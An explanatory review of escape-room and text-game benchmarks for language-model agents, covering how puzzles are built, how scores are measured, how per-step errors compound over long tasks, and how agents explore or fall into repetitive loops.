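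Phan and colleagues instead measure progress by labelled checkpoints, which mark essential puzzles and other milestones, much like EscapeBench's key steps. Checkpoints avoid giving credit for optional extras, but someone has to choose them, and an agent may find a route they don't cover. For example, a ScienceWorld agent that melted its ice over a campfire would not reach a checkpoint for switching on the stove. If all checkpoints count equally, an easy one also counts as much as a hard one. In the room with the rusty key, picking up a can of lubricant in plain view counts as much as entering the code.

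TextQuests also has a separate mode in which the agent starts with the games' complete official hint booklets and has to find the relevant clue and act on it. EscapeBench gives one instruction at a time, and only when the agent is stuck. Progress with the booklets partly measures how well a model uses a long document, so it is not comparable with EscapeBench's early exit progress, which is measured only up to the first hint.

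The step budget limits the score that even a perfect player can reach. Cui and colleagues stop every run after 100 steps, which they consider long enough for an agent to correct its mistakes in the easier worlds but too short for a random agent to succeed by luck. The shortest Jericho games take 17 steps to complete and the longest more than 500, so no agent could finish the longest ones. The best agents earned less than 25% of the available points in Jericho, but some of the points they missed were impossible to reach in 100 steps. With the same budget, a perfect player would run out of steps just before the exit in an average EscapeBench game.

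Two scores from the same collection of games may not be comparable. GPT-4o scored 53.2 points in Jericho, more than twice what the best agents of 2026 scored in Cui and colleagues' tests, even though GPT-4o is a much older and weaker model. Cui and colleagues blame such inconsistencies on researchers who simplify the tasks or give agents privileged information. A different selection of games or a longer step budget could also cause them.

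## How are the puzzles made, and what makes one hard?

People wrote the puzzles in EscapeBench, while a program generates those in AgentEscapeBench. Solving a hand-written puzzle can require one surprising idea, such as rubbing soap on a zipper. Generated puzzles contain no such ideas, but the program can make them as long as the designers want and calculate the answers in advance.

### Turning existing games into text

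Qian and colleagues recruited eight students in the United States to transcribe existing online escape games. All had a background in computer science and had played escape games before. The students used each game's official guide to extract the logic of the solution and the details of the scenes, tools and items. Qian and colleagues then checked the resulting files with a program and by hand.

The three versions of each game share one solution and differ only in their text, so a model that can't work out one step may well get stuck at that step in all three. An average over the 36 settings therefore covers fewer than 36 independent puzzles.

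Qian and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o write the games, which would have made it easy to add more. The model often left out objects the player needs, and it couldn't balance difficulty across scenarios. Its scenarios had about 12 key steps each, compared with about 34 in an average hand-written game. Its ideas were also fairly ordinary. In one, the player looks at an ancient scroll through a magnifying glass and finds hidden formulas. In another, which Qian and colleagues call "partially creative", the player washes a rusty key, scrapes it with a coin and opens a cabinet. They expected later models to take over more of the work, so the failure of a 2024 model is weak evidence of what a 2026 model could write.

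### Three wordings of the same puzzle

In one EscapeBench puzzle, the player has to fit a leather belt to a set of gears so that one gear can turn the others. The table shows how the text changes between the three versions.

| Text | Easy | Normal | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the gears | One gear stands apart, and something that would connect them is missing | Same | Same |
| Description of the belt | About a metre long, black and tough, and would make a good transmission | About a metre long, black and tough | Same as normal |
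| Reply to a wrong action on the gears | Suggests assembling something in the gear set | Same | No clue |

In the easy version, the agent can match the word "transmission" in one description to the missing connection in the other. In the normal version, it has to realize that a belt, which people usually wear, could link two gears because it is a long, tough strip of leather. If it applies the wrong object to the gears, it still gets a suggestion to assemble something. In the difficult version, a wrong attempt produces no clue, so the agent may not learn that the gears are worth trying again.

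Qian and colleagues found that the harder wordings generally led to more hints and more steps. The required actions do not change, so the comparison isolates the effect of wording. Part of the difficulty of a "creative" puzzle therefore lies in a few words of description, such as whether the designer writes "tough" or the easier "good transmission".

### Building a puzzle backwards from its goal

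The generator behind AgentEscapeBench builds each puzzle in six stages. To illustrate each stage, this section uses an invented five-node puzzle based on the kinds of function the generator uses. A node is a function or an object in the puzzle's dependency graph, a diagram that shows which steps need the results of earlier ones.

In the first stage, Guo and colleagues prepared a library of templates for 32 functions, 16 objects that carry information, 4 containers that can hide other things, and 2 special endpoints. The functions include multiplying large numbers, finding the shortest route on a map, unzipping a file and decoding a cipher. Each template specifies the type of every input and output, such as number, text or file.

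In the second stage, the program builds the graph, starting from the goal. It picks a random function as the goal and lists that function's inputs. It then picks one of these inputs at random and looks for a node that can supply it, either one already in the graph or a new one from the library. When it adds a new node, it adds that node's inputs to the list. The program stops when the graph has the required number of nodes.

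Suppose it picks multiplication as the goal of the five-node puzzle.

| Node | What it supplies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiplier (the goal) | The final answer | Two numbers |
| 2. Divisor finder | The multiplier's first number | Two numbers, whose greatest common divisor it finds |
| 3. Route finder | The multiplier's second number, which is the length of a route | A map, a start and an end |
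| 4. Unzipper | The map | An archive and a password |
| 5. Cipher decoder | The password | A coded text and a shift |

After adding the route finder, the program has to fill in the divisor finder's first number. It can add another function to supply that number or reuse the route length. The chance that it tries to reuse an existing node is 0.3 + 0.3 × k/n, where k is the number of nodes so far and n is the target number. With three nodes out of five, that is 48%. In this puzzle it reuses the route length, so two later steps depend on the same earlier result.

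The program also rejects connections that would create a loop. For example, the route finder produces text (the list of places along the route) as well as a number, and that text could serve as the archive's password. The agent would then need the route to open the archive and the map in the archive to find the route, so the program adds the cipher decoder instead. It also discards any graph with the same structure as an earlier one.

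Six inputs still have no source: the divisor finder's second number, the start and end of the route, the archive, the coded text and the shift. The program marks them in the third stage, and a language model gives them values in the fourth. Here the number is 18, the route runs from the Gate to the Tower, the coded text is RZO and the shift is 3. Each value has to suit the function that uses it, so an encryption key, for example, must have the right length.

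In the fifth stage, the program runs the graph forwards:

1. Moving each letter of RZO back three places gives OWL.
2. The password OWL opens the archive, which contains the map.
3. The shortest route from the Gate to the Tower is 12.
4. The greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6.
5. Multiplying 6 by 12 gives 72, the answer.

If the run fails, the program throws the puzzle away.

In the last stage, a language model writes a story around the nodes in one of eight styles, including cyberpunk, fantasy and detective fiction. In a detective story, the cipher decoder might become a brass dial on a dead professor's desk, and the text might mention that he never locked a case without it. The story has to hint at the connections without giving away the whole solution. The program then checks that no value is missing and that the goal is reachable. People also tried the finished puzzles, and at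 least one person solved each.

This method can produce any number of new puzzles, which also guards against memorized solutions. But the program connects nodes by type, so any text can become a password and any number can go into a multiplication. It can't represent the fact that soap is slippery, so it can't generate the zipper puzzle.

### What the agent has to work out

The agent starts with a description of the room and of the functions and objects it can see. Other functions and objects appear only after it solves an earlier node. The agent succeeds if it submits the correct final value, which is 72 in the five-node puzzle.

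Guo and colleagues publish a full record of Claude Opus 4.6 solving a ten-node puzzle in 12 turns without a mistake. Claude inspected all ten functions in the first three turns, called them in the next eight, and submitted the answer in the last. For many inputs, the descriptions stated which function supplied the value, but for others, such as the password of an archive, Claude had to find the match itself. Once it had read everything, most of the remaining work was keeping track of results and copying them correctly. The belt and the gears are hard in a different way, because the agent needs only one idea but gets little help in finding it.

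A puzzle can be easier than its number of nodes suggests, as the same record shows. The goal was to raise a base to a power and take the remainder after dividing by a third number. The base was the greatest common divisor of two other numbers, which was 1. Any power of 1 is 1, so the answer had to be 1 for any divisor larger than 1. The multiplication that produced the power, and the checksum used in that multiplication, had no effect on the answer. A program that joins functions at random will sometimes create steps that don't affect the answer, and it doesn't check for them.

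### Results by number of nodes

Guo and colleagues generated 270 tasks, with 60 each at 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes and 30 at 25 nodes. They tested sixteen models, with one attempt per task. People used the same interface, and each task in the human baseline was attempted once by one person. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. A dash means the model wasn't tested at that level, usually because it was already doing badly.

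| Player | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 70.0 | 31.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 86.7 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 33.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 78.3 | 65.0 | 58.3 | 36.7 | – |
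| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 86.7 | 63.3 | 31.7 | 15.0 | – |
| GPT-5 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 20.0 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 5.0 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 51.7 | 35.0 | 23.3 | 11.7 | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 88.3 | 58.3 | 16.7 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 76.7 | 35.0 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.0 | 11.7 | 6.7 | – | – |
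| Qwen3 8B | 28.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |

Small puzzles are a poor guide to performance on large ones. Kimi K2.5 solved more five-node tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, but fewer than half as many as Claude at 20 nodes. Guo and colleagues' figures show a three-way tie at 10 nodes and a small lead for Gemini 3.1 Pro at 15, although they write that Claude had the highest success rate at every level above five nodes.

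Agents often solved much of a puzzle without finishing it. At 20 nodes, MiniMax M2 completed 5% of tasks but solved 43% of the nodes. At 25 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 13% of tasks and solved 74% of the nodes, while Claude completed 60% and solved 82%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents' main weakness is in chaining results together rather than in individual calls. These figures alone don't establish that. An agent that solves 19 of 20 nodes still fails the task, so ordinary, scattered mistakes would also produce a large gap between the two measures.

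On tasks with five nodes, however, people and two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, completed a larger share of the tasks than of the nodes. GPT-5.4 completed 96.7% of the tasks and solved 92% of the nodes, while people completed 98.3% and solved 96%. This would be impossible if every completed task required solving every node, so agents and people must sometimes have reached the answer without solving a node in the recorded way. They may have done a simple calculation themselves, or the node may not have affected the answer.

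Guo and colleagues also looked at two kinds of mistake. One is the premature call, where the agent calls a function before solving the nodes that supply the function's inputs. In the five-node puzzle, an example is calling the multiplier before finding the route length. At five nodes, fewer than 9% of most models' calls to functions that depend on other nodes were premature. At 20 nodes, the rate was 17% for Claude, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% for MiniMax M2 and 45% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro.

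The other mistake is to ignore an earlier result, for example by giving the multiplier the 18 from the room's description instead of the 6 from the divisor finder. At five nodes, most models used the correct earlier results in 77% to 90% of the calls that needed them. At 20 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of such calls and Claude in 48%, while weaker models fell below 20%.

These rates can make an agent look worse than it is because they count every call. An agent may handle most of a puzzle well, then make twenty bad guesses at the one node where it is stuck. On 20-node puzzles, Claude used the correct earlier results in fewer than half of the relevant calls, yet it solved 71% of the tasks. It must have recovered from many of its mistakes, helped by an environment that marks each input of a failed call as right or wrong.

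Some models also had trouble with function calls. At 20 nodes, MiniMax M2 left out a required input about 13 times per task, GPT-5 about 11 times, and Claude about once every three tasks. GPT-5 failed 43% of even the smallest puzzles, so the number of nodes doesn't explain all of its failures.

### Does ability collapse in longer puzzles?

Longer puzzles give an agent more chances to fail, so success would fall with length even if the agent handled every node equally well. The decline therefore may not reflect the sharp fall in ability that Guo and colleagues describe when they write that the capacity to chain results "degrades superlinearly with graph depth".

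Suppose an agent solves each node with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others, and that one failure ruins the puzzle. Its chance of solving all n nodes is then

success = pⁿ.

An agent with p = 0.98 solves 90% of puzzles with five nodes and 60% of puzzles with 25, although it is equally reliable at every node. For puzzles with n nodes, p is the nth root of the success rate. The next table gives the value of p that would produce each player's result.

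| Player | 5 nodes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Claude's success rate per node barely changes. A constant rate of 98% would give overall success rates of 90%, 82%, 74%, 67% and 60%, and the measured rates were 90%, 83%, 80%, 71% and 60%. With 60 tasks or fewer at each level, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Claude's results therefore fit a steady failure rate of about 2% per node, which compounds as nodes are added, and show no collapse.

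Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate per node did not stay constant, but fell in the largest puzzles. At a rate of 0.98 per node, it would have completed about 18 of the 30 largest puzzles. It completed 4, and the chance of completing so few at that rate is less than one in a million. GPT-5.4 declined more gradually. Several weaker models also became less reliable per node, with Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro falling from 0.97 at five nodes to 0.91 at 20. Guo and colleagues' reading therefore holds for many of the models but not for the best one.

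Claude still needed more calls per node in the larger puzzles. It made 13 calls per task at five nodes (2.6 per node) and 101 at 20 nodes (5.1 per node), while the minimum stays at about 1.8 per node. So p measures the chance that the agent eventually solves a node, after any retries. Claude's first attempts probably got worse as the puzzles grew, but the budget gave it enough steps to correct them.

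A model with a lower step limit, or one that wastes more calls, might run out of steps. This may partly explain Gemini's difficulty, since its calls more than doubled between 15 and 20 nodes, from 66 to 151. Guo and colleagues don't give call counts for 25 nodes, so this is a guess.

### When errors lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that whenever researchers apply this formula to agents, they assume that the success rate per step is constant and that the agent never corrects a mistake. If both assumptions hold, a small improvement in the success rate per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete. An agent with p = 0.98 solves half of all puzzles with 34 nodes, while one with p = 0.99 solves half of those with 68.

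Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the rate is constant. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

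To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. With only correct answers in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers, which shows that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after reading its own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

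The two DeepSeek models in AgentEscapeBench fit this pattern only loosely. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length, has a p of about 0.95 to 0.96 at all four levels, while DeepSeek-Chat starts at 0.97 and ends at 0.95. Guo and colleagues write that the reasoning model did worse at every level, but in their figures the two models tie at 15 nodes and the reasoning model leads slightly at 20. Different results on a few tasks would change this comparison.

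Other work on long tasks also finds that the success rate per step often falls. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making production decisions, average accuracy per step drops from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 runs, Qwen3 30B completed 22% of long tasks, where a constant rate would predict 33%. But average success across the ten models was slightly higher on the longest tasks (52.1%) than on the next longest (50.5%). No version of the simple formula can explain that increase, though the longest tasks may have had easier steps.

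Success can also fall more slowly than the formula predicts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and success is often correlated across steps. Suppose an agent never fails in half of the puzzles and solves each node with probability 0.96 in the other half. Its average per node is 0.98, from which the formula predicts that it will complete 60% of puzzles with 25 nodes, but it completes 68%. Claude's steady 0.98 could therefore result from two opposite effects if larger puzzles make each node harder and retries make up for the loss.

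### Does the shape of the graph matter?

Guo and colleagues set the number of nodes in each level, although they describe the levels as increasing "dependency depth". Five nodes can form a long chain, as in the puzzle with the archive and the map, where each step needs the one before. They can also form a shallow graph in which four functions each supply one input to the goal, so the agent can do those four steps in any order.

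In *ArbiGraph*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) varied the arrangement of steps while keeping their number fixed. They connected 18 problems at a time, which involved either mathematics or predicting the output of Python code. The agent had to report the answers to earlier problems to get the data for the next one. If it reported a wrong answer, it received different data without being told, so a mistake usually made all the later answers wrong too. They arranged the same problems in a chain, in a braid of interwoven strands, and in a fan that spreads out and comes back together.

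The arrangement had no consistent effect on success, although small effects remain possible. The order of the problems in the prompt had a larger effect on one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose success rate fell by 16 percentage points when some problems came before the ones they depended on. As with the belt and the gears, the presentation changed the difficulty without changing the solution.

Golikov and colleagues also measured how often each model solved each problem on its own, which Guo and colleagues did not do for their nodes. Multiplying a model's rates for the problems in a long task gives its expected success rate if length adds only more chances to fail. All three models did worse than that.

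| Model | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 35.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11.0 |

Gemma, for instance, solved the Python problems 99.9% of the time when they were given separately. At that rate, it should have completed about 99% of the chains, but it completed 56%.

Individual problems were harder for the model when they were part of a long task. In 78% to 100% of failed runs with the problems listed in order, the first mistake came at a problem for which the model had received the right data, so most failures didn't begin with a forgotten or miscopied result. Qwen also did worse on the first problem in the chain, which doesn't depend on any other. Its accuracy there fell from 98% to 93% in mathematics when 17 other problems came with it.

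Claude's constant p in AgentEscapeBench therefore has two possible explanations. Claude may solve about 98% of nodes under any conditions, or it may solve nearly all of them in isolation and about two percentage points fewer when they belong to a larger puzzle. Running each node as a separate task would show which explanation is correct.

### How large is the gap between people and models?

At 25 nodes, people solved 24 of 30 tasks (80%) and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 18 of 30 (60%). The 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of underlying success rates that fit these results reasonably well, are 63% to 90% for people and 42% to 75% for Claude. The true gap at this level could be close to zero or more than 40 points.

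The evidence for people's overall lead is stronger. Across all 270 tasks, people solved 240 (89%) and Claude about 213 (79%), and people were ahead at every level. A ten-point gap over so many tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that people cope better with length itself. Guo and colleagues describe people's decline as "graceful" and models' decline as steeper. Measured per node, people failed about 0.3% of the time in the smallest puzzles and 0.9% in the largest, while Claude stayed at about 2%. People's lower failure rate per node is enough to widen the gap in longer puzzles, even if they have no special ability to handle length. The change in the human rate is uncertain because it depends on a single failure among the 60 smallest puzzles.

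Guo and colleagues included only puzzles that at least one person could solve, so none of the 25-node puzzles was impossible. The people and models that failed them must have made mistakes or given up.

### Results from newer models

No AgentEscapeBench results seem to be available for the successors of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The closest substitute is a set of escape rooms that Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) generated for *MAADBench* to study how groups of agents go wrong. Each room contains several puzzles, and the agents must solve some before others. Each puzzle is a fixed series of actions, such as reading a clue, solving a math or coding problem, and calling a function. Several agents with different jobs share the work, all running on the same model.

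| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 63.0% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 42.0% | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 35.3% | 11.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 19.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 performed 89% of individual actions correctly but completed only 48% of the rooms, so small errors add up here too. Its scores are lower than those of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but they are not directly comparable because the rooms are different, the agents have to pass messages to one another, and Ma and colleagues switched off the external functions in half of the runs.

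The extreme rooms have more puzzles and more complicated connections than the hard ones, yet three of the five models did at least as well in them. GPT-5.4's score fell almost to zero. Compared with the other models, it was weakest at choosing which puzzle to do next, which it got right 66% of the time, against 95% for Claude Opus 4.8. More connections make a room much harder for a model that often picks the wrong puzzle, but not necessarily for other models.

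Later models also have trouble with chained problems outside escape rooms. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) contains 30 large problems, each made by joining two to thirteen smaller ones, and the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 43% of the 30. Some failures had causes other than long chains. Of the 90 responses from three models, 40 contained no final answer that the scoring program could read, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused some problems whose text was in code. With 30 problems, the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 27% to 61%, so the estimate of its ability is no more precise than Guo and colleagues' estimate for Claude at 25 nodes.

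## Do the agents explore, or do they repeat themselves?

Most agents explore for a while and then start repeating themselves. Stronger models keep finding new things for longer. But in text adventures written for people, about half of the runs by strong models still contain a cycle of repeated actions.

### Four kinds of error in EscapeBench

Qian and colleagues sort the mistakes of their basic agent into four kinds and give an example of each, all from the same game.

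| Error | Example | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid action | Qwen2.5-7B clicks the unlisted decoration around the van door | Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Useless repetition | Llama 3.1 70B clicks a magazine, reads that nothing happens, and clicks it again | All models |
| Superficial attempt | Gemini 1.5 Pro clicks a safe with a card slot, then leaves with the right card still in its bag | Larger models |
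| Ignoring the environment | GPT-4o tries its keys on the screwed-on licence plate | All models |

Llama repeated a click that had just failed. Gemini gave up on the safe after one click, even though the safe was a promising object and the game listed the card among the tools Gemini could apply. A rule against repeating failed actions would have prevented Llama's second click, but it would not have kept Gemini at the safe.

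Qian and colleagues say that people rarely make any of these mistakes. Their examples show what the errors look like, but measuring how much an agent explores requires a complete log and a precise rule for counting.

### Measuring exploration in a short log

The invented log below comes from the room with the rusty key. The agent starts with the text "You are in the hallway."

| Step | Action | Reply | New text? |
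|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | click(chest) | The chest opens. There is a rusty key inside. | Yes |
| 2 | click(key) | You take the rusty key. | Yes |
| 3 | apply(key, safe) | Nothing happens. | Yes |
| 4 | click(portrait) | The number 1672 is on the frame. | Yes |
| 5 | apply(key, portrait) | Nothing happens. | No |
| 6 | move(To the cabinet close-up) | You see a digital lock that needs a card. | Yes |
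| 7 | apply(key, digital lock) | Nothing happens. | No |
| 8 | move(To the hallway) | You are in the hallway. | No |
| 9 | apply(key, safe) | Nothing happens. | No |
| 10 | click(lubricant) | You take the lubricant. | Yes |
| 11 | apply(key, safe) | Nothing happens. | No |
| 12 | apply(lubricant, safe) | Nothing happens. | No |

Let o₀ be the starting text, oₜ the reply to action t, and T the number of actions (here, 12). Four measures describe the run.

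| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states visited | The number of different texts among o₀, o₁, …, o_T | 7 |
| Late novelty | New texts in the last T/4 steps ÷ (T/4) | 1/3 = 33% |
| Yield of new actions | First-time actions that succeed and produce a new text ÷ all first-time actions | 5/10 = 50% |
| Repeated failures | Failed actions that had already failed earlier ÷ T | 2/12 = 17% |

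Half of the agent's new actions made progress, so it had not run out of things to try. But it went back to the safe twice with the same rusty key and never tried the lubricant on the key.

These measures use the text of the replies as a substitute for the state of the world, as *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) also does. The substitute is imperfect because "Nothing happens", which is ALFWorld's reply to every failed command, counts as a state in the log even though the world did not change.

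The number of loops also depends on how repetition is defined. Gurjar and colleagues count a loop when an agent gives the same command in response to the same text. By that rule the log has no loops, even though the agent tried to open the safe three times, because each attempt came after a different reply. Counting every repeated command would be too broad, because it would penalize an agent for trying the key again after oiling it, which is the correct move.

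All four measures also treat every new text as equally valuable. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, instead list M facts in advance that a good explorer should discover, and calculate the share that the agent finds:

coverage = (1/M) × Σ 1[fact i found],

where 1[…] is 1 if the agent found the fact and 0 if it did not. Suppose the list for the room has eight facts. The agent in the log found the key, the lubricant, the code and the lock's need for a card. It did not find out that the lubricant cleans the key, that the clean key opens the safe, that the safe holds the card, or that the lock asks for a code after the card. Its coverage is 4/8, or 50%.

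Ye and colleagues put agents into ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game for up to 100 steps, gave them no task and told them to explore freely. Agents trained only to complete tasks did not reliably learn to explore, and often stopped early or kept returning to a few familiar objects. Ye and colleagues got better results by alternating between training that rewarded completed tasks and training that rewarded coverage.

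### How TALES detects repetition

Cui and colleagues have released 47,022 logs, which make it possible to study repetition on a much larger scale. The logs cover 76 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) on the 122 tasks of TALES, as revised in late 2026, mostly with five runs per task of up to 100 steps each. They prompt the model to get the highest score and give one short command at a time, and suggest typing "help" when stuck.

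Cui and colleagues then check the logs with two automatic detectors. One looks for repeated failures, which they treat as a sign that the agent is not learning the rules of the world. It goes through each log twice, first for commands that the agent keeps repeating despite error messages, then for longer cycles that repeat word for word. Commands count as repeats only if their wording is identical, so an agent isn't penalized for trying "oil key" and then "put oil on key" to find a phrase the parser accepts.

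The other detector looks for references to absent objects. It replays the run and compares each command with the program's own record of where everything is. It sorts these errors into three groups:

- The object has never existed, as when an agent in the room with the rusty key reaches for a hammer.
- The object existed earlier but is gone, such as a card that the lock has swallowed.
- The object is in another place, as when the agent tries to click the portrait from the cabinet close-up.

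The ten best models average between 4.4 and 9.5 failures per game on the two detectors combined, while the median for all configurations is 32. Models with lower scores generally have more failures, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). The table shows some typical results and two exceptions, with scores given as percentages of the available points.

| Model | TextWorld | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho | All of TALES | Failures per game |
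|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 22.2 | 63.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 16.9 | 61.3 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 56.7 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 40.6 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.4 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 6.9 | 35.1 | 132.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 81.4 |

Gemma averages more failures than there are steps in a run, so one command can evidently count as more than one failure. Llama 4 Maverick has few failures but a very low score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning has nearly the same number (11.2) and scores 52.5. Avoiding repetition is therefore not enough to score well, since an agent can also waste its steps on varied but useless commands.

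### Synthetic games and games written for people

The best models have nearly solved the synthetic games, which researchers built for testing agents. Jericho's 54 human-written games are much harder. The highest score on them within 100 steps is 24.9%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Following the walkthroughs for 100 steps would earn only 58.2% of the points, so GPT-6 Astra earned a little over two-fifths of what a player following them would have. The comparison is approximate because a walkthrough isn't always the fastest way to collect points. In *Zork I*, for example, Claude Opus 5 averaged 32.2% in 100 steps, while the walkthrough reaches 29.1%. But seven of the Jericho games take no more than 50 steps to complete, and Cui and colleagues found that even the best models they analyzed did not complete these consistently.

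The overall TALES score also depends on abilities other than exploration. Cui and colleagues recommend starting with a simple check called Simon Says. In the basic version, the game displays an action at each turn and the agent repeats it. In the memory version, the agent gets the whole list of actions at the start and has to perform them in order. Each correct action earns a point, and a mistake restarts the game.

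Simon Says involves no exploration, yet models' average scores on it have a correlation of 0.79 with their scores on the whole of TALES. They account for about 62% of the variation in TALES scores between models (0.79²). Nine of the 122 TALES tasks are versions of Simon Says, so the two scores overlap slightly, but not enough to explain most of the correlation. Much of the difference between weak and strong models on TALES therefore probably comes from how well they follow instructions and keep their place in a long record.

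### What happens late in a run?

Cui and colleagues examined the Jericho logs of five strong configurations that reason at length before answering and five that do not. Each configuration played 54 games five times, for a total of 1,350 runs per group.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16.2% | 10.0% |
| Games completed | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Runs with a repeated cycle of actions | 51.2% | 52.4% |
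| Runs that gained points in the last 25 actions | 33.6% | 19.5% |
| New observations in the last quarter | 52.8% | 37.9% |
| Yield of new actions | 76.5% | 65.8% |

The reasoning models got into cycles as often as the models without reasoning, but they were more likely to still be making progress near the end of a run. A model without reasoning typically tries the obvious ideas and then repeats itself. In one game of *Zork I*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 40 points by step 71, then spent its last 30 actions walking through places it had already visited and retrying things that had not worked.

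Reasoning may not cause the whole difference, because the two groups contain different models. The reasoning group includes Claude Opus 4.6, for example, which is much newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison because Cui and colleagues tested it both ways. Reasoning reduced its repetition, cutting failures per game from 15.7 to 11.2, but its TALES score barely moved (52.5 with reasoning, 52.1 without) and its Jericho score was slightly lower (12.5 with, 13.0 without).

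In the newly generated text games of *AgentOdyssey* (2026), agents' actions also become less varied over time. Some agents keep trying to enter restricted areas during combat, despite repeated messages that they can't.

*LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) gave models text maps and found that many of them tended to move up and right. They got stuck in corners, in "death loops" that lasted from tens of steps to more than a hundred. On the medium map, random moves covered 46% of the area, while runs that got stuck in the first corner covered about 16% to 25%. Models trained to reason were mostly less affected.

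An agent can also explore poorly by settling too early on something that works. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), one task is to find the highest point of a hilly landscape by asking about one location at a time. Qwen2.5-7B often found a small hill and spent most of its remaining questions on the area around it. Simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found did better than the language models on every task.

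### Do more steps help?

More steps could help an agent that is still exploring at step 100, but not one stuck in a loop. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of a longer budget by giving seven models 300 steps, with one run per game. This produced gains of up to 16.4% in Jericho, but most runs that reached the 100-step limit had already stalled by then.

Cui and colleagues could largely predict from the first 100 steps, mostly in the other environments, which models would gain. The best predictor, which compared the variety of observations in steps 71–100 with the variety in steps 1–30, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the later gain. Models that repeated failures more often tended to gain less (a correlation of −0.82). References to absent objects had a weaker correlation of −0.39, perhaps because an agent can make such a mistake once and move on. The study compared several predictors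 on only seven models, so the highest correlation is probably somewhat inflated.

An earlier experiment gave three configurations 1,000 steps in *Zork I*. OpenAI's o3 improved from 13.3% to 20.9% of the points, still below the 29.1% that the walkthrough reaches in 100 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 15.3% with reasoning and 16.9% without it, although without reasoning it began typing "quit" repeatedly after step 479. The newest models make far better use of extra steps. GPT-6 Astra rose from 24.9% of Jericho's points at 100 steps to 66.9% at 500, partly by following walkthroughs it remembers.

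### When is a wasted step a mistake?

Neither TALES detector covers strategic action, which Cui and colleagues define as choosing actions that lead towards the goal in a limited number of steps. They consider this the main weakness of agents in Jericho, but admit they cannot measure it cleanly because exploration can look like wasted effort.

Whether a step is a mistake depends on what the agent already knew. The log records what the agent read during the game, but not what it learned in training about everyday objects or this particular game.

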